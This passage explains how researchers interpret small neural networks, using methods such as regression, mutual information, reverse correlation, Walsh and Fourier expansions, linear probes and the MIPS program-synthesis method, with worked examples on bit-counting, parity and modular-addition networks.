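A unit may depend on more than one feature, and *regression* estimates their contributions together. It finds the constant b₀ and the weights b₁, b₂, … that minimize the total squared difference between b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … and the unit's activation. R² is the share of the activation's variance that the fitted formula explains. With a single feature, R² equals r².

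Regressing each unit on the four separate bits gives

- h1 ≈ 0.69 + 0.125x₁ + 0.125x₂ + 0.125x₃ + 0.125x₄
- h2 ≈ −0.06 + 0.375x₁ + 0.375x₂ + 0.375x₃ + 0.375x₄
- g ≈ 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

The decoy is now easy to recognise because its last two weights are 0 and the four bits explain 67% of its variance, twice as much as a straight-line fit on k alone. For h1 and h2, the separate bits explain no more than k does.

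Equal weights do not prove that a unit is a counter. For example, if a unit is on when the first two bits are both 1 or the last two are both 1, every bit has the same weight by symmetry, 0.375, exactly as for h2. But 1100 switches this unit on and 1010 does not, although both contain two 1s, and the unit's η² with k is 0.66. The regression on single bits cannot detect this because it adds up their separate effects, while this unit depends on which bits are 1 together.

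The investigator can add combinations as further features. The decoy is exactly x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so adding x₁x₂ raises R² to 1. For parity, the single bits explain none of the variance, and neither does any product of two or three bits coded as −1 and +1 (the quantities that Walsh coefficients measure). A regression on k, k² and k³ also has R² = 0, but adding k⁴ makes the fit perfect. It is simpler to use a separate yes/no feature for each value of k. The fitted values are then the conditional means, and R² equals η².

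Regression is most useful when features are correlated. In a set balanced by count, a unit that copies the first bit also correlates with k, but a regression on both gives the first bit a weight of 1 and k a weight of 0. This works only if the two features don't always vary together.

In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) trained a recurrent network to copy strings of the letters a and b, using 2,500 strings of up to nine letters. The part that reads the string had only four LSTM units, a type of unit that stores a running value and updates it at each step. After training, one unit tracked the string's length by falling by about 1 with each letter, reaching −6.99 for one string of seven letters. A second recorded the number of b's minus the number of a's, plus 1 if the string ended in a. A third indicated how the string began. The fourth was harder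 to describe. It was positive only for strings made up of b's, except perhaps for a final a, and otherwise varied with both the length and how far b's outnumbered a's.

No single correlation adequately describes the second unit. Apart from its bonus for a final a, the unit equals the number of b's minus the number of a's. If lengths from 1 to 9 are equally likely and the letters are random, this difference has r = 0.65 with the number of b's, −0.65 with the number of a's, and 0 with length. A regression on both letter counts fits it perfectly, with weights of 1 for b's and −1 for a's.

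In larger networks, single units follow a feature less closely. Shi and colleagues also trained an English-to-French translator with 1,000 LSTM units in each layer and recorded its units as it read 143,379 words. The second-layer unit that best followed the length of the sentence so far had an R² of 0.894, a correlation of about 0.95 in absolute value. They concluded that no single unit tracked length perfectly.

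### Mutual information

*Mutual information* is the most general of these statistics. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is 0 only when the two are independent, it is the same in both directions, and the relation may have any shape. For a unit that is on or off, it depends only on the conditional means m_v, the overall mean ā and the proportions p_v:

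I = Σ p_v [ m_v log₂(m_v/ā) + (1 − m_v) log₂((1 − m_v)/(1 − ā)) ]

When m_v = 0 or 1 makes the formula multiply 0 by a logarithm, that product counts as 0. For h1, the string with k = 0 contributes (1/16) × log₂ 16 = 0.25, and the other fifteen together contribute (15/16) × log₂(16/15) = 0.09, for a total of 0.34 bits. The total is 0.90 bits for h2 and 1 bit for parity. Mutual information therefore detects the parity relation that r missed.

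Mutual information alone does not clearly separate h1 from the decoy g, which shares 0.32 bits with k, almost as much as h1 does. h1 scores low even though k determines it, because it is nearly always on and so has little uncertainty (entropy) to remove. Dividing the mutual information by the unit's entropy corrects for this and gives 1 for h1 and 0.39 for g.

The correction matters when researchers select units with a fixed cut-off. *Neurons in Large Language Models* classed a neuron as positional if its mutual information with position exceeded 0.05. A neuron active only at the first ten of 2,048 positions would score 0.045 bits and fall below the cut-off, even though position completely determines whether it is active and its η² would be 1.

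Real-valued activations raise a worse problem, because the exact activation can identify the whole input. Suppose training produces a unit that adds the four bits with weights of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.04. For practical purposes this unit counts ones. But each of the sixteen strings gives a different sum, so the exact activation determines every feature of the string. Its mutual information is 1 bit with the first bit, 1 bit with parity, and the maximum possible with any other feature. Rounding the activation to the nearest whole number preserves the information about k but cuts the information about the first bit to 0.22 bits. The result therefore depends on how the investigator chooses to round.

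The same difficulty confused a long debate about whole layers. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a network on 12-bit inputs, sorted its activations into 30 ranges, and reported that the hidden layers first gained information and then lost some of their information about the input. They thought this second phase might explain why networks generalise. Saxe and others used ReLUs and 100 ranges and did not find the second phase. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, explain that if each of the 4,096 inputs produces a distinct activation, the information stays at log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits throughout training. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) accordingly attributes the reported changes to how the activations were sorted into ranges.

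Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the problem by making the network round its activations during training, so that they could compute the information exactly. With tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, the last hidden layer discarded information. With ReLUs, they saw no such loss in the hidden layers. The choice of ranges therefore does not fully explain the original finding, but the finding does not hold for all networks.

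A small experiment shows that mutual information may reveal little about what a network does. A team in a research sprint at SERI MATS, a training programme in AI alignment, trained 20 networks to return the first bit of a five-bit string and 20 to return a fixed bit chosen at random for each string. The team expected the second group to be more alike inside, because a network can do little except memorise a random function as a table, whereas it could copy a bit in many ways. To compare two layers, the team divided the layers' mutual information by their combined total information, so that identical information would score 1. It counted activations as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001 per unit on average.

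The results were hard to interpret. Networks that had learned the simple function seemed able to discard more of the input, and the lowest values were slightly higher for the random function, but the graphs were noisy. The team scored the similarity of two networks by averaging over all pairs of layers, and comparing a network with itself did not give the highest score. The team counted the results as evidence against its theory and stronger evidence that it had chosen its experiments badly.

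The number of distinct activations may partly explain this. There are 32 five-bit strings, so a layer that gives each one a different activation carries 5 bits, whichever function the network has learned. Any two such layers score 1, and a tolerance of 0.00001 merges very few activations. The measure also doesn't single out the first bit, the one feature known to matter to half of the networks. The team later wrote code to compare which inputs made particular units highly active, but the sprint ended before they could analyse the data.

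## Finding features that were not on the list

A table of units and features contains only features that somebody thought of. If a unit responds to something else, its whole row may show weak relations, and the investigator learns only that the list is incomplete. The investigator can search more widely in two ways. One is *reverse correlation*, which starts with a unit's activations and works back to the inputs that cause them. The other is to expand the activations in a complete set of features, meaning a set large enough to describe any function of the input.

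### Reverse correlation

To apply reverse correlation, the investigator runs many random inputs and averages them, weighting each by the unit's activation. Let xᵢ be the i-th input, written as a list of numbers, let x̄ be the average of all the inputs, and let aᵢ be the activation. The result is a list with one number for each input element:

v = Σ aᵢ (xᵢ − x̄) / Σ aᵢ

For a unit that is either on or off, v is the average of the inputs that switch it on minus the average of all inputs. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers present noise to a neuron and average the stretches of noise just before each spike. *Spike-triggered covariance* (Samengo and Gollisch, 2012) explains that this amounts to correlating the spikes with the stimulus.

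In the four-bit network, twelve strings activate the decoy g. The first and second bits are each 1 in eight of these strings, and the third and fourth are each 1 in six. Subtracting the overall average of ½ from each bit's average over these strings gives v = (0.17, 0.17, 0, 0). The nonzero entries identify the first two bits, even though the investigator never proposed a feature that combines them. For h2, v is 0.14 in every position.

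The vector v points in exactly the same direction as the unit's input weights when two conditions hold. First, the activation must be a function of a single weighted sum, a = f(w·x), which engineers call a linear filter followed by a nonlinearity. Second, the inputs must be *spherically symmetric*, meaning that any two inputs of the same length (the square root of the sum of their squared elements) are equally likely. The simplest way to generate such inputs is to draw every element independently from the same Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0.

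Samengo and Gollisch summarise a short geometric proof. Reflecting any input about the line through w keeps the part along w and reverses the part perpendicular to it. The reflected input has the same length as the original, so it is equally likely. It also has the same weighted sum, so it produces the same activation. The two perpendicular parts therefore cancel in the average, which leaves only a multiple of w. The size of that multiple depends on f and can be zero.

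Bit strings do not meet the second condition, because the mirror image of a string is often not a string of bits. Suppose a threshold unit has a weight of 2 on the first bit, a weight of 1 on each of the other three, and a threshold of 2.5. Eight strings switch it on. The first bit is set in seven of these, and each of the others is set in five, so v = (0.375, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125). The first bit appears to count three times as much as each of the others, but its weight is only twice as large. With Gaussian inputs, the ratio would approach 2.

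If the unit is not a function of one weighted sum, v is only an approximation. xcorr's essay *Reverse correlation* describes v as the linear part of a polynomial fitted by least squares. It also shows that, for Gaussian inputs, v is proportional to a smoothed gradient, so v indicates how to change an input to raise the activation. Under both descriptions, v depends on which inputs the investigator chose and where they are centred. For instance, flipping any bit of 0000 raises the parity output from 0 to 1, but flipping any bit of 1000 lowers it from 1 to 0.

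### Averaged images from artificial networks

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) brought the method from neuroscience to artificial networks. They trained a small classifier to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then gave it a million images of pure noise and averaged the ones it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as those digits. The network classified most of the noise as 8.

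To measure how much information the averages contained, Borji and Lin used them as templates and assigned each real test digit to the template it matched best. This was correct 25.8% of the time, against 10% for guessing. They did the same for a logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and chooses the largest. Its averages were correct 47.6% of the time, although they did not look like digits. Its weights, used as templates, were correct 83.8% of the time, so averaging lost much of the information even in a nearly linear classifier. This may be partly because the choice of a digit depends on ten weighted sums at once, which breaks the first condition.

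Borji and Lin also averaged noise according to the responses of single hidden units, and report that this recovered the trained filters. The theory predicts this result for the first layer, because each unit there applies a function to one weighted sum of pixels. Researchers can usually read those weights directly in an artificial network, so reverse correlation is more useful for deeper units, which have no pixel weights.

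In another experiment, Borji and Lin put a small X in the top-left corner of half the zeros in the training set and labelled those images as 1. The network then handled ordinary digits almost perfectly but classified zeros with the mark as 1. When they averaged its responses to noise, a strong spot appeared where the X had been. The method can therefore reveal a feature that an investigator with a list of loops, strokes and slants would have had no reason to test.

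Researchers still use this kind of average. Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, trained an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 16 ReLUs. For each hidden unit, they averaged the training images that activate it and subtracted the average of those that do not. They call the result a feature balance map. Its positive areas have more ink, on average, in the images that activate the unit, and its negative areas have less. They read the maps together with the output weights and found that each digit depends on a combination of supporting and opposing units.

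Because Yerrapati and colleagues averaged real digits instead of noise, their maps mix what a unit responds to with what digits look like. A pixel can appear important because it tends to be dark when an important pixel is dark. The five strings that fill with 1s from the left have the same problem. h2 is active for 1100, 1110 and 1111 and inactive for 0000 and 1000. Subtracting the average inactive string from the average active string gives (0.5, 1, 0.67, 0.33), although h2 gives all four bits the same weight.

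Borji and Lin describe a correction for correlated inputs, which is equivalent to a linear regression of the activation on the input. For the five strings, the regression gives the second bit a weight of 1 and the others 0, because h2 equals the second bit on all five. The correction therefore can't make up for a poor choice of inputs.

### When the average is zero

Reverse correlation finds nothing for parity, although parity is a function of a single weighted sum, k. Eight strings have an odd number of 1s, and each bit is 1 in four of them, so v = (0, 0, 0, 0). The function rises and falls as k increases, and the contributions of different counts cancel. More generally, v is zero for any unit that always gives the same response to an input and its opposite, if the two are equally likely. Samengo and Gollisch give the example of a standard model of certain cells in the visual cortex, which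 adds the squared outputs of two filters and so responds the same way when light and dark are swapped.

For such units, the investigator can look at how the inputs spread instead of where their average lies. The method is called *spike-triggered covariance*. If m is the average input weighted by activation, the calculation is

C = Σ aᵢ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ / Σ aᵢ − Cov(x)

where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of all the inputs. The eigenvectors of C are directions in input space, and each eigenvalue is the amount by which the spread in that direction differs between the weighted inputs and all inputs. For Gaussian inputs, any direction that does not affect the unit has an eigenvalue of 0, apart from sampling error.

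In *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, Dehghani (2026) compared the two methods on simulated units with 120,000 random inputs. For a unit with an ordinary rising response, the average input had a correlation of 0.990 with the true filter. For a unit that responds to the square of the filtered input, that correlation fell to 0.061, but the leading direction of the covariance analysis had a correlation of 0.989 with the true filter. An investigator using only the average would have concluded that the second unit had no preference, although it was highly selective.

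Covariance analysis can also find several filters at once. *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* (2012) notes that the number of non-zero eigenvalues equals the number of filters, but that the method requires Gaussian inputs and is practical only when there are few filters. Samengo and Gollisch relax the Gaussian requirement. They prove that, for any spherically symmetric inputs, all irrelevant directions share the same eigenvalue, which may not be 0, so the relevant directions stand out from this common value. The analysis can still miss a relevant direction if the spread along it does not change. With Gaussian inputs, this happens when the response is an exponential function of the weighted sum, but the average reveals the direction in that case. The usual remedy is to compute both the average and the covariance.

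Covariance detects the parity of two bits but not of four. In the two-bit strings with odd parity, 01 and 10, the bits are always opposite, so their covariance is −¼ instead of 0. Among the eight four-bit strings with odd parity, any two bits take each of the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 twice. Random bits also take these combinations equally often, so every entry of C is 0.

### A complete set of features

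For binary inputs, a complete set of features consists of all the products of bits. It is convenient to code each bit as s = 2x − 1, so that 0 becomes −1 and 1 becomes +1. For any subset S of the bits, let χ_S be the product of their codes, with χ_S = 1 for the empty subset. The *Walsh coefficient* c_S is the average of a × χ_S over all possible strings. The activation is then exactly

a = Σ c_S χ_S

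with one term for each subset. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) calls the products parity functions, because each gives the parity of the bits in its subset, and explains that every real-valued function of bits has an expansion of this kind. With two bits, there are four coefficients. In the description of *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026), one is a constant bias, two give the dependence on each bit alone, and one gives their interaction.

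To find h2's coefficient for the first bit, count the strings that switch h2 on. The first bit is 1 in seven of them and 0 in four, so the coefficient is (7 − 4)/16 = 3/16. For the first two bits together, the codes are equal in five of the eleven strings and different in six, which gives −1/16. The same method gives the coefficients of every unit:

| Subset of bits | Number of subsets | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Output |
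|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant) | 1 | 15/16 | 11/16 | 5/16 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| Each single bit | 4 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Each pair | 6 | −1/16 | −1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Each triple | 4 | 1/16 | −1/16 | −1/16 | 1/16 | 0 |
| All four | 1 | −1/16 | 3/16 | −3/16 | 1/16 | −1/2 |

The output column is h1 − h2 + h3 − h4. The single-bit, pair and triple terms cancel, and the four-bit terms add up to −8/16, so parity has only two terms, ½ − ½ s₁s₂s₃s₄.

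The squares of all sixteen coefficients add up to the unit's mean squared activation. For h2, the total is (121 + 4 × 9 + 6 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 9)/256 = 176/256 = 11/16, as expected, because h2 is 1 on 11 of the 16 strings. Without the constant term, the sum is the variance, 55/256. Single bits account for 36/55 of the variance, or 65%, matching the squared correlation of h2 with k. Pairs account for 11%, triples for 7% and the four-bit product for 16%.

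The single-bit coefficients contain the same information as reverse correlation. If the bits are coded as −1 and +1, each element of v for h2 is 3/16 divided by the mean activation of 11/16. The pair coefficients contain the information that covariance analysis adds, and the remaining coefficients cover groups of three or more bits.

The coefficients also show whether a unit is a true counter. A unit's activation depends only on k exactly when all subsets of the same size have equal coefficients. The unit that is on when the first two bits are both 1 or the last two are both 1 has the same single-bit coefficients as h2, but its coefficient is 3/16 for those two pairs and −1/16 for the other four, so it is not a true counter. For the decoy g, only four of the sixteen coefficients are nonzero: the constant (3/4), the first two bits (1/4 each) and their product (−1/4).

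These exact relations hold only when every string has equal weight. In a set of inputs balanced by k, the products correlate with one another, and the squared averages no longer add up to the mean square.

The main difficulty is that n bits give 2ⁿ terms. For 20 bits, there are about a million terms, and a standard method, the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, computes all their coefficients with about 21 million additions and subtractions. For 100 bits, there are more than 10³⁰ terms, too many to list.

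The investigator can compute only the terms with few bits. A 16-bit expansion has just 137 terms with at most two bits. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) cites a proof by Gorji and others that neural networks are biased towards terms with few bits, which gives this approach some theoretical support. However, it would miss the parity of 16 bits, because the only term in parity besides the constant is the product of all sixteen bits.

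Another option is to search for the large coefficients. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm divides the subsets into groups, estimates the sum of squared coefficients in each, discards the groups with small totals, and keeps dividing the rest. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to neural networks. The original algorithm must try arbitrary inputs, which may be unlike anything the network normally receives, so the paper modifies the search to work with ordinary data. It reports intuitive explanations in cases where other methods failed, but calls the work a first step whose strengths and limitations need further validation.

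Searching for large coefficients fails when a unit has none. In the 16-bit version of the parity network, h16 is on only when every bit is 1. This rule is short, but its expansion has 65,536 coefficients of 1/65,536 each, so none stands out. A random sample of 10,000 strings usually misses the all-ones string, in which case every estimated coefficient is 0. A complete set of features can describe any unit exactly, but the description may be far too long to understand.

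### Networks that add modulo a prime

The best-known success in using a complete set of features is with networks that do modular addition. Such a network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 113, there are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs, few enough to run the network on all of them.

The natural complete set here consists of the waves cos(2πfa/113) and sin(2πfa/113) for each frequency f from 1 to 56. Together with a constant, they make 113 features of a, which is also the number of values a can take. Multiplying each feature of a by each feature of b gives 12,769 features of the pair, enough to describe any activation. Describing an activation this way is called the *discrete Fourier transform*, and Walsh coefficients are the equivalent for bits. Someone who had listed only a, b and a + b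 as features would have found very little, because a unit that follows cos(2πfa/113) has r = −0.02 with a, whatever the frequency.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that the activations of small transformers trained on this task contained only a few of these frequencies. They used that finding to work out the algorithm, which turns addition into rotation around a circle. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets it out in steps. For each important frequency, with ω = 2πf/113, the network

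1. represents a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and b in the same way;
2. combines them by the rule cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb), and a similar rule for the sine;
3. gives each possible answer c a score of cos(ω(a + b − c)), and adds up the scores from the different frequencies.

The score for one frequency is 1 if c is correct and 0.998 for the closest wrong answers, so one frequency would leave little margin for error. Answers that nearly tie at one frequency are usually far apart at another, so adding the scores across frequencies separates them. Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights and activations, and also tested it by removing Fourier components. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for p = 113 in a study of networks that compose elements of mathematical groups.

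Finding the same frequencies in two networks does not show that they use the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues named the method above the *clock* and described an alternative, the *pizza*. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) states the difference in terms of the points E_a = (cos ωa, sin ωa) and E_b = (cos ωb, sin ωb). A clock network adds their angles, which requires multiplying parts of one by parts of the other. A pizza network simply adds the points:

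E_a + E_b = 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) × (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2))

Doubling the angle of this sum gives the angle for a + b, so the network can still recover the answer. But the length of the sum depends on the difference between a and b. With a = 0, b = 56 and f = 1, the two points are almost opposite, and their sum has a length of only 0.03. At f = 2, they almost coincide, and the length is 2.00. A pizza network therefore relies on other frequencies when the sum at one frequency is close to zero.

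Both algorithms use the same wave features of a and b individually, so correlating units with those features cannot distinguish the algorithms. Zhong and colleagues used two other measures. *Distance irrelevance* measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on a − b, and is high for a clock. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether small changes to the representations of a and b affect the output in the same way, as they should if the network only adds the two. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues also showed that one network can run several algorithms in parallel.

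Later work treats the clock and the pizza as versions of a more general procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares this procedure to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors, but waves can approximate this method. In one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, which adds modulo 59, some neurons have a frequency of 15, so they repeat every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 steps. If such a neuron is strongly active at one number, it is also strongly active at the numbers 4 above and 4 below. Its activity therefore roughly indicates the remainder after division by 4, and neurons with other frequencies narrow down the answer.

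The paper finds the same pattern in a clock network. After it relabels the numbers so that the pizza neurons' waves line up, those neurons look almost identical to the simple neurons of other networks. The two algorithms still differ in how they combine a and b, so whether they count as one or two depends on how much detail the explanation should include.

Multiplication modulo a prime was harder to explain because the networks appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this came from using the wrong complete set. It trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113 and analysed it with waves suited to multiplication. These rely on the fact that every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder of some power of 3 after division by 113. The exponent is the number's *discrete logarithm*, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴,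 and 7 is the remainder of 3⁸. Their product, 567, has remainder 2, as does 3¹².

Using waves in the exponent instead of the number itself, the paper found only a few frequencies, and the neurons grouped clearly by frequency. The network had reduced multiplication to adding exponents. Number theory explains why it had looked so complicated before. When the cosine and sine of a single wave in the exponent are expanded in ordinary waves, their combined strength is the same at every frequency from 1 to 56. A dense spectrum is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks a simple algorithm. An investigator could have found the simpler description here by ordering the numbers from 1 to 112 by exponent and then applying the ordinary Fourier transform.

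## Features carried by several units together

A layer can hold a feature exactly even though none of its units follows that feature closely. Suppose a network that reads four bits has two hidden units that compute

a = k + 2(x₁ − x₂)

b = k − 2(x₁ − x₂)

where k is the count of ones. The second terms cancel when the two are added, so the average of a and b is k for every string. For 1000, a is 3 and b is −1, with average 1. For 0111, a is 1 and b is 5, with average 3.

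Neither unit looks like a counter by itself. Over the sixteen strings, k has variance 1 and 2(x₁ − x₂) has variance 2, and the two are uncorrelated. The variance of a is therefore 3 and its covariance with k is 1, so the correlation between a and k is r = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, and b has the same correlation with k.

| | r with k | r with x₁ | r with x₂ | r with x₃ | r with x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.58 | 0.87 | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
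| b | 0.58 | −0.29 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| (a + b)/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An investigator who reads the first two rows will probably label a as a first-bit unit and b as a second-bit unit, and conclude that this layer doesn't do any counting. The correlation ratio doesn't help, because x₁ − x₂ averages 0 among strings with the same k. The conditional means therefore lie on a straight line, and η² is only 1/3, the same as r². The decoy g, which doesn't count, has the same r and a slightly higher η².

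### Linear probes

The usual remedy is a *linear probe*, which reverses the regression described earlier. Instead of predicting one unit from several features, the investigator predicts one feature from all the units. The probe has the form

f ≈ w₀ + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

and least squares finds the weights. For a and b, the fit gives each unit a weight of ½ and a constant of 0, and R² rises from 1/3 for either unit alone to 1 for the pair.

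The thermometer code also spreads its features over several units. No single unit has a correlation above 0.81 with k, but h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 equals k. For parity, the strongest correlation with any single unit is 0.40 in absolute value, but a probe predicts parity perfectly and recovers the network's output weights.

A linear probe can miss a feature that is present. Units a and b together determine k, and k determines parity, but a linear probe for parity on a and b has an R² of 0. This is because both units are weighted sums of the bits, and no weighted sum of the bits explains any of parity's variance.

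A probe's success can also mislead. Suppose a layer has 16 units whose activations on the 16 possible inputs are *linearly independent*, meaning that no unit's list of activations is a weighted sum of the other units' lists. Let H be the 16-by-16 table of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. For any feature f, the equations Hw = f then have exactly one solution, so a probe with the weights w reproduces f without error. This is true of k and parity, of all 65,536 ways to label the inputs 0 or 1, and of 16 random numbers.

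The reason is clearest when each unit switches on for just one of the sixteen strings. The probe's weight for each unit is then the feature's value on that unit's string, so the weights form a lookup table and the layer has only identified the input.

The same problem is weaker with fewer units. If m units and a constant are linearly independent over n inputs, a probe for a randomly shuffled feature explains m/(n − 1) of its variance on average. For the sixteen strings, that is 13% with two units, 27% with four and 100% with fifteen. An R² of 1 is therefore informative if the probe uses only a and b, but not if it uses fifteen such units. A high score means little without comparison to the score of a baseline network, such as an untrained one.

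A probe can score well above the baseline even if the hidden units haven't computed the feature. If four units each copy one of the four bits, a probe can predict k perfectly because the probe itself adds the bits. The score shows that a later layer could compute k as a weighted sum of the units, but that layer may not use k.

### Averaging the whole layer

The investigator can also extend the conditional mean curve from one unit to all of them. For each value of the feature, the investigator averages each unit's activation over the inputs with that value. These averages give one point in a space with one dimension per unit. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) then finds the direction in which the points for different values vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

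For a and b, the averages at k = 0 to 4 are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). They lie on a straight line, and the first component, which weights a and b equally, captures all of their variance.

Averaging over strings with the same k before applying PCA removes variation unrelated to the count. Without this step, PCA on the sixteen original pairs of activations gives the difference a − b as the first component. This difference equals 4(x₁ − x₂), which is unrelated to the count, but it captures 67% of the variance because the two bits affect these units more than the count does.

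The averages also show a shape that a probe does not. For the thermometer code, they form a path from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1, 1) that switches on one unit at a time, so each step is at right angles to the one before. With equal weight on each count, the four principal components capture 65%, 18%, 10% and 7% of the variance, so the path does not lie in a line or a plane. A linear probe still predicts k perfectly, but it measures only each point's position along one direction and ignores the other three.

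### Changing coordinates

Once the investigator knows which combinations matter, it can be simpler to rewrite the layer in terms of them. Let u = (a + b)/2 and v = (a − b)/4, so that u = k and v = x₁ − x₂. If the next layer uses a and b with weights p and q, then

pa + qb = (p + q)u + 2(p − q)v

The network with hidden values u and v and these adjusted weights gives the same output as the original network for every input. Correlating each hidden value with k now shows that u carries k, because u has r = 1 with k and v has r = 0.

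We can rewrite the thermometer code in the same way. The difference h1 − h2 is 1 only when k = 1, h2 − h3 only when k = 2, and h3 − h4 only when k = 3, while h4 is 1 only when k = 4. Each of these new coordinates responds to a single count, whereas the original units switch on and stay on as the count rises. Both sets carry the same information, and a later layer can read either with suitable weights.

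In a recurrent network, changing the coordinates of the hidden state also requires changing the update rule. If the rule is hᵢ = Whᵢ₋₁ + Vxᵢ + c, then replacing h with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, changes W to AWA⁻¹, V to AV and c to Ac. The readout weights are multiplied by A⁻¹.

This freedom to recombine units does not generally extend across a nonlinear function such as a ReLU. On the string 1000, a = 3 and b = −1, so their average, u, is 1. Applying a ReLU to u gives 1, but applying it to a and b first gives 3 and 0, whose average is 1.5. An investigator can recombine activations after the ReLU and adjust the weights applied to them, but generally can't make an equivalent change before the ReLU. ARC's recurrent networks apply a ReLU to every hidden unit at every step, so their original units have a special status that a and b do not.

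### From hidden states to a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this kind of analysis for small recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a network on a task and then tries to write a Python program that does the same thing. At each step, one function computes the network's new hidden state from the old one and the current input, and another computes the output from the hidden state. Both functions are small ReLU networks that end in a linear layer, so the hidden state does not pass through a ReLU and its coordinate system can be changed freely.

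MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task. It trains five networks of each size until one of them is right on every example in a test batch of 65,536, then looks for a smaller size that also works. The remaining steps are as follows:

1. MIPS changes the coordinates of the hidden state so that its numbers affect one another as little as possible, removes unnecessary constants, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
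2. It runs the training examples and records the hidden state after every step. If the states form a few tight clusters, MIPS treats them as combinations of bits. If they form a regular grid, it treats them as combinations of whole numbers.
3. It builds a *finite state machine*, which is a list of the possible states with a table giving the next state for each state and input, and another giving the output.
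4. It searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce these tables and inserts them into a program with a loop.

In one dimension, the second step amounts to finding the greatest common divisor of the gaps between hidden values. Michaud and colleagues give the example of hidden values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, and those whole numbers replace the activations. In several dimensions, MIPS looks for a matrix A and an offset b that give each hidden state as h = Az + b, where z is a list of whole numbers. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), adds that MIPS accepts a grid only if the reconstruction error is small. On a scale where 0 is a perfect grid and 1 is no structure, any cut-off between 0.01 and 0.1 gave the same results.

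The first step, a change of coordinates, made it clear how one network adds the last five numbers it has read. After the change, each variable in the program held one of those numbers, and the output was their sum. Without it, the program described the same network but stored five mixtures of past inputs, with updates such as b − c − d − e + x + 480.

One of the 62 tasks was to report, after each bit, the parity of all the bits so far. The smallest successful network carried just one number from step to step. As a bit representation, that number has two clusters, which MIPS can call 0 and 1. If a is the stored bit and b the new input bit, the state machine is

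| Stored bit a | Input bit b | New stored bit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

MIPS can always write such a table as a list of the cases that give 1, here "(not a and b) or (a and not b)", and it then looks for a shorter expression. The program it produced starts with a = 0, replaces a with a XOR b for each new bit b, and outputs a. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For the string 1011, a becomes 1, 1, 0 and then 1, which is the correct parity.

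Unlike the four-bit thermometer network's algorithm, this one stores only whether the number of ones is odd. After four random bits, its hidden number therefore has a correlation of r = 0 with k, and an investigator who knew the thermometer network and looked for a counter would not find one.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which received examples of the input and output and three attempts at each task, solved 30, but missed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. These results date from January 2024 and are a poor guide to current language models. They also overstate how often MIPS would succeed on an arbitrary task, because Michaud and colleagues kept only the tasks for which training had produced a network with 100% accuracy, so even the 30 networks that MIPS failed to explain worked.

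Michaud and colleagues describe two main reasons MIPS failed. In some networks, the hidden states were close to a grid, but noise or nonlinearity pushed a few of them to the wrong whole number. This happened on a task about the difference between the absolute values of two successive numbers. A person could guess the rule from the resulting table, but MIPS needs a formula that fits every entry, so a few wrong entries make it fail. Other networks had no grid. Those that output the most frequent number so far used continuous values, which MIPS cannot represent.

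MIPS may also have failed on some tasks because there were too many possible labelings to try. When the hidden states represent b bits, MIPS tries every way of assigning the 2ᵇ clusters to the 2ᵇ bit strings. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 2 × 10¹³ for four. MIPS solved the parity of the last two bits and of the last three, which need four and eight states, but failed on the parity of the last four, which needs sixteen.

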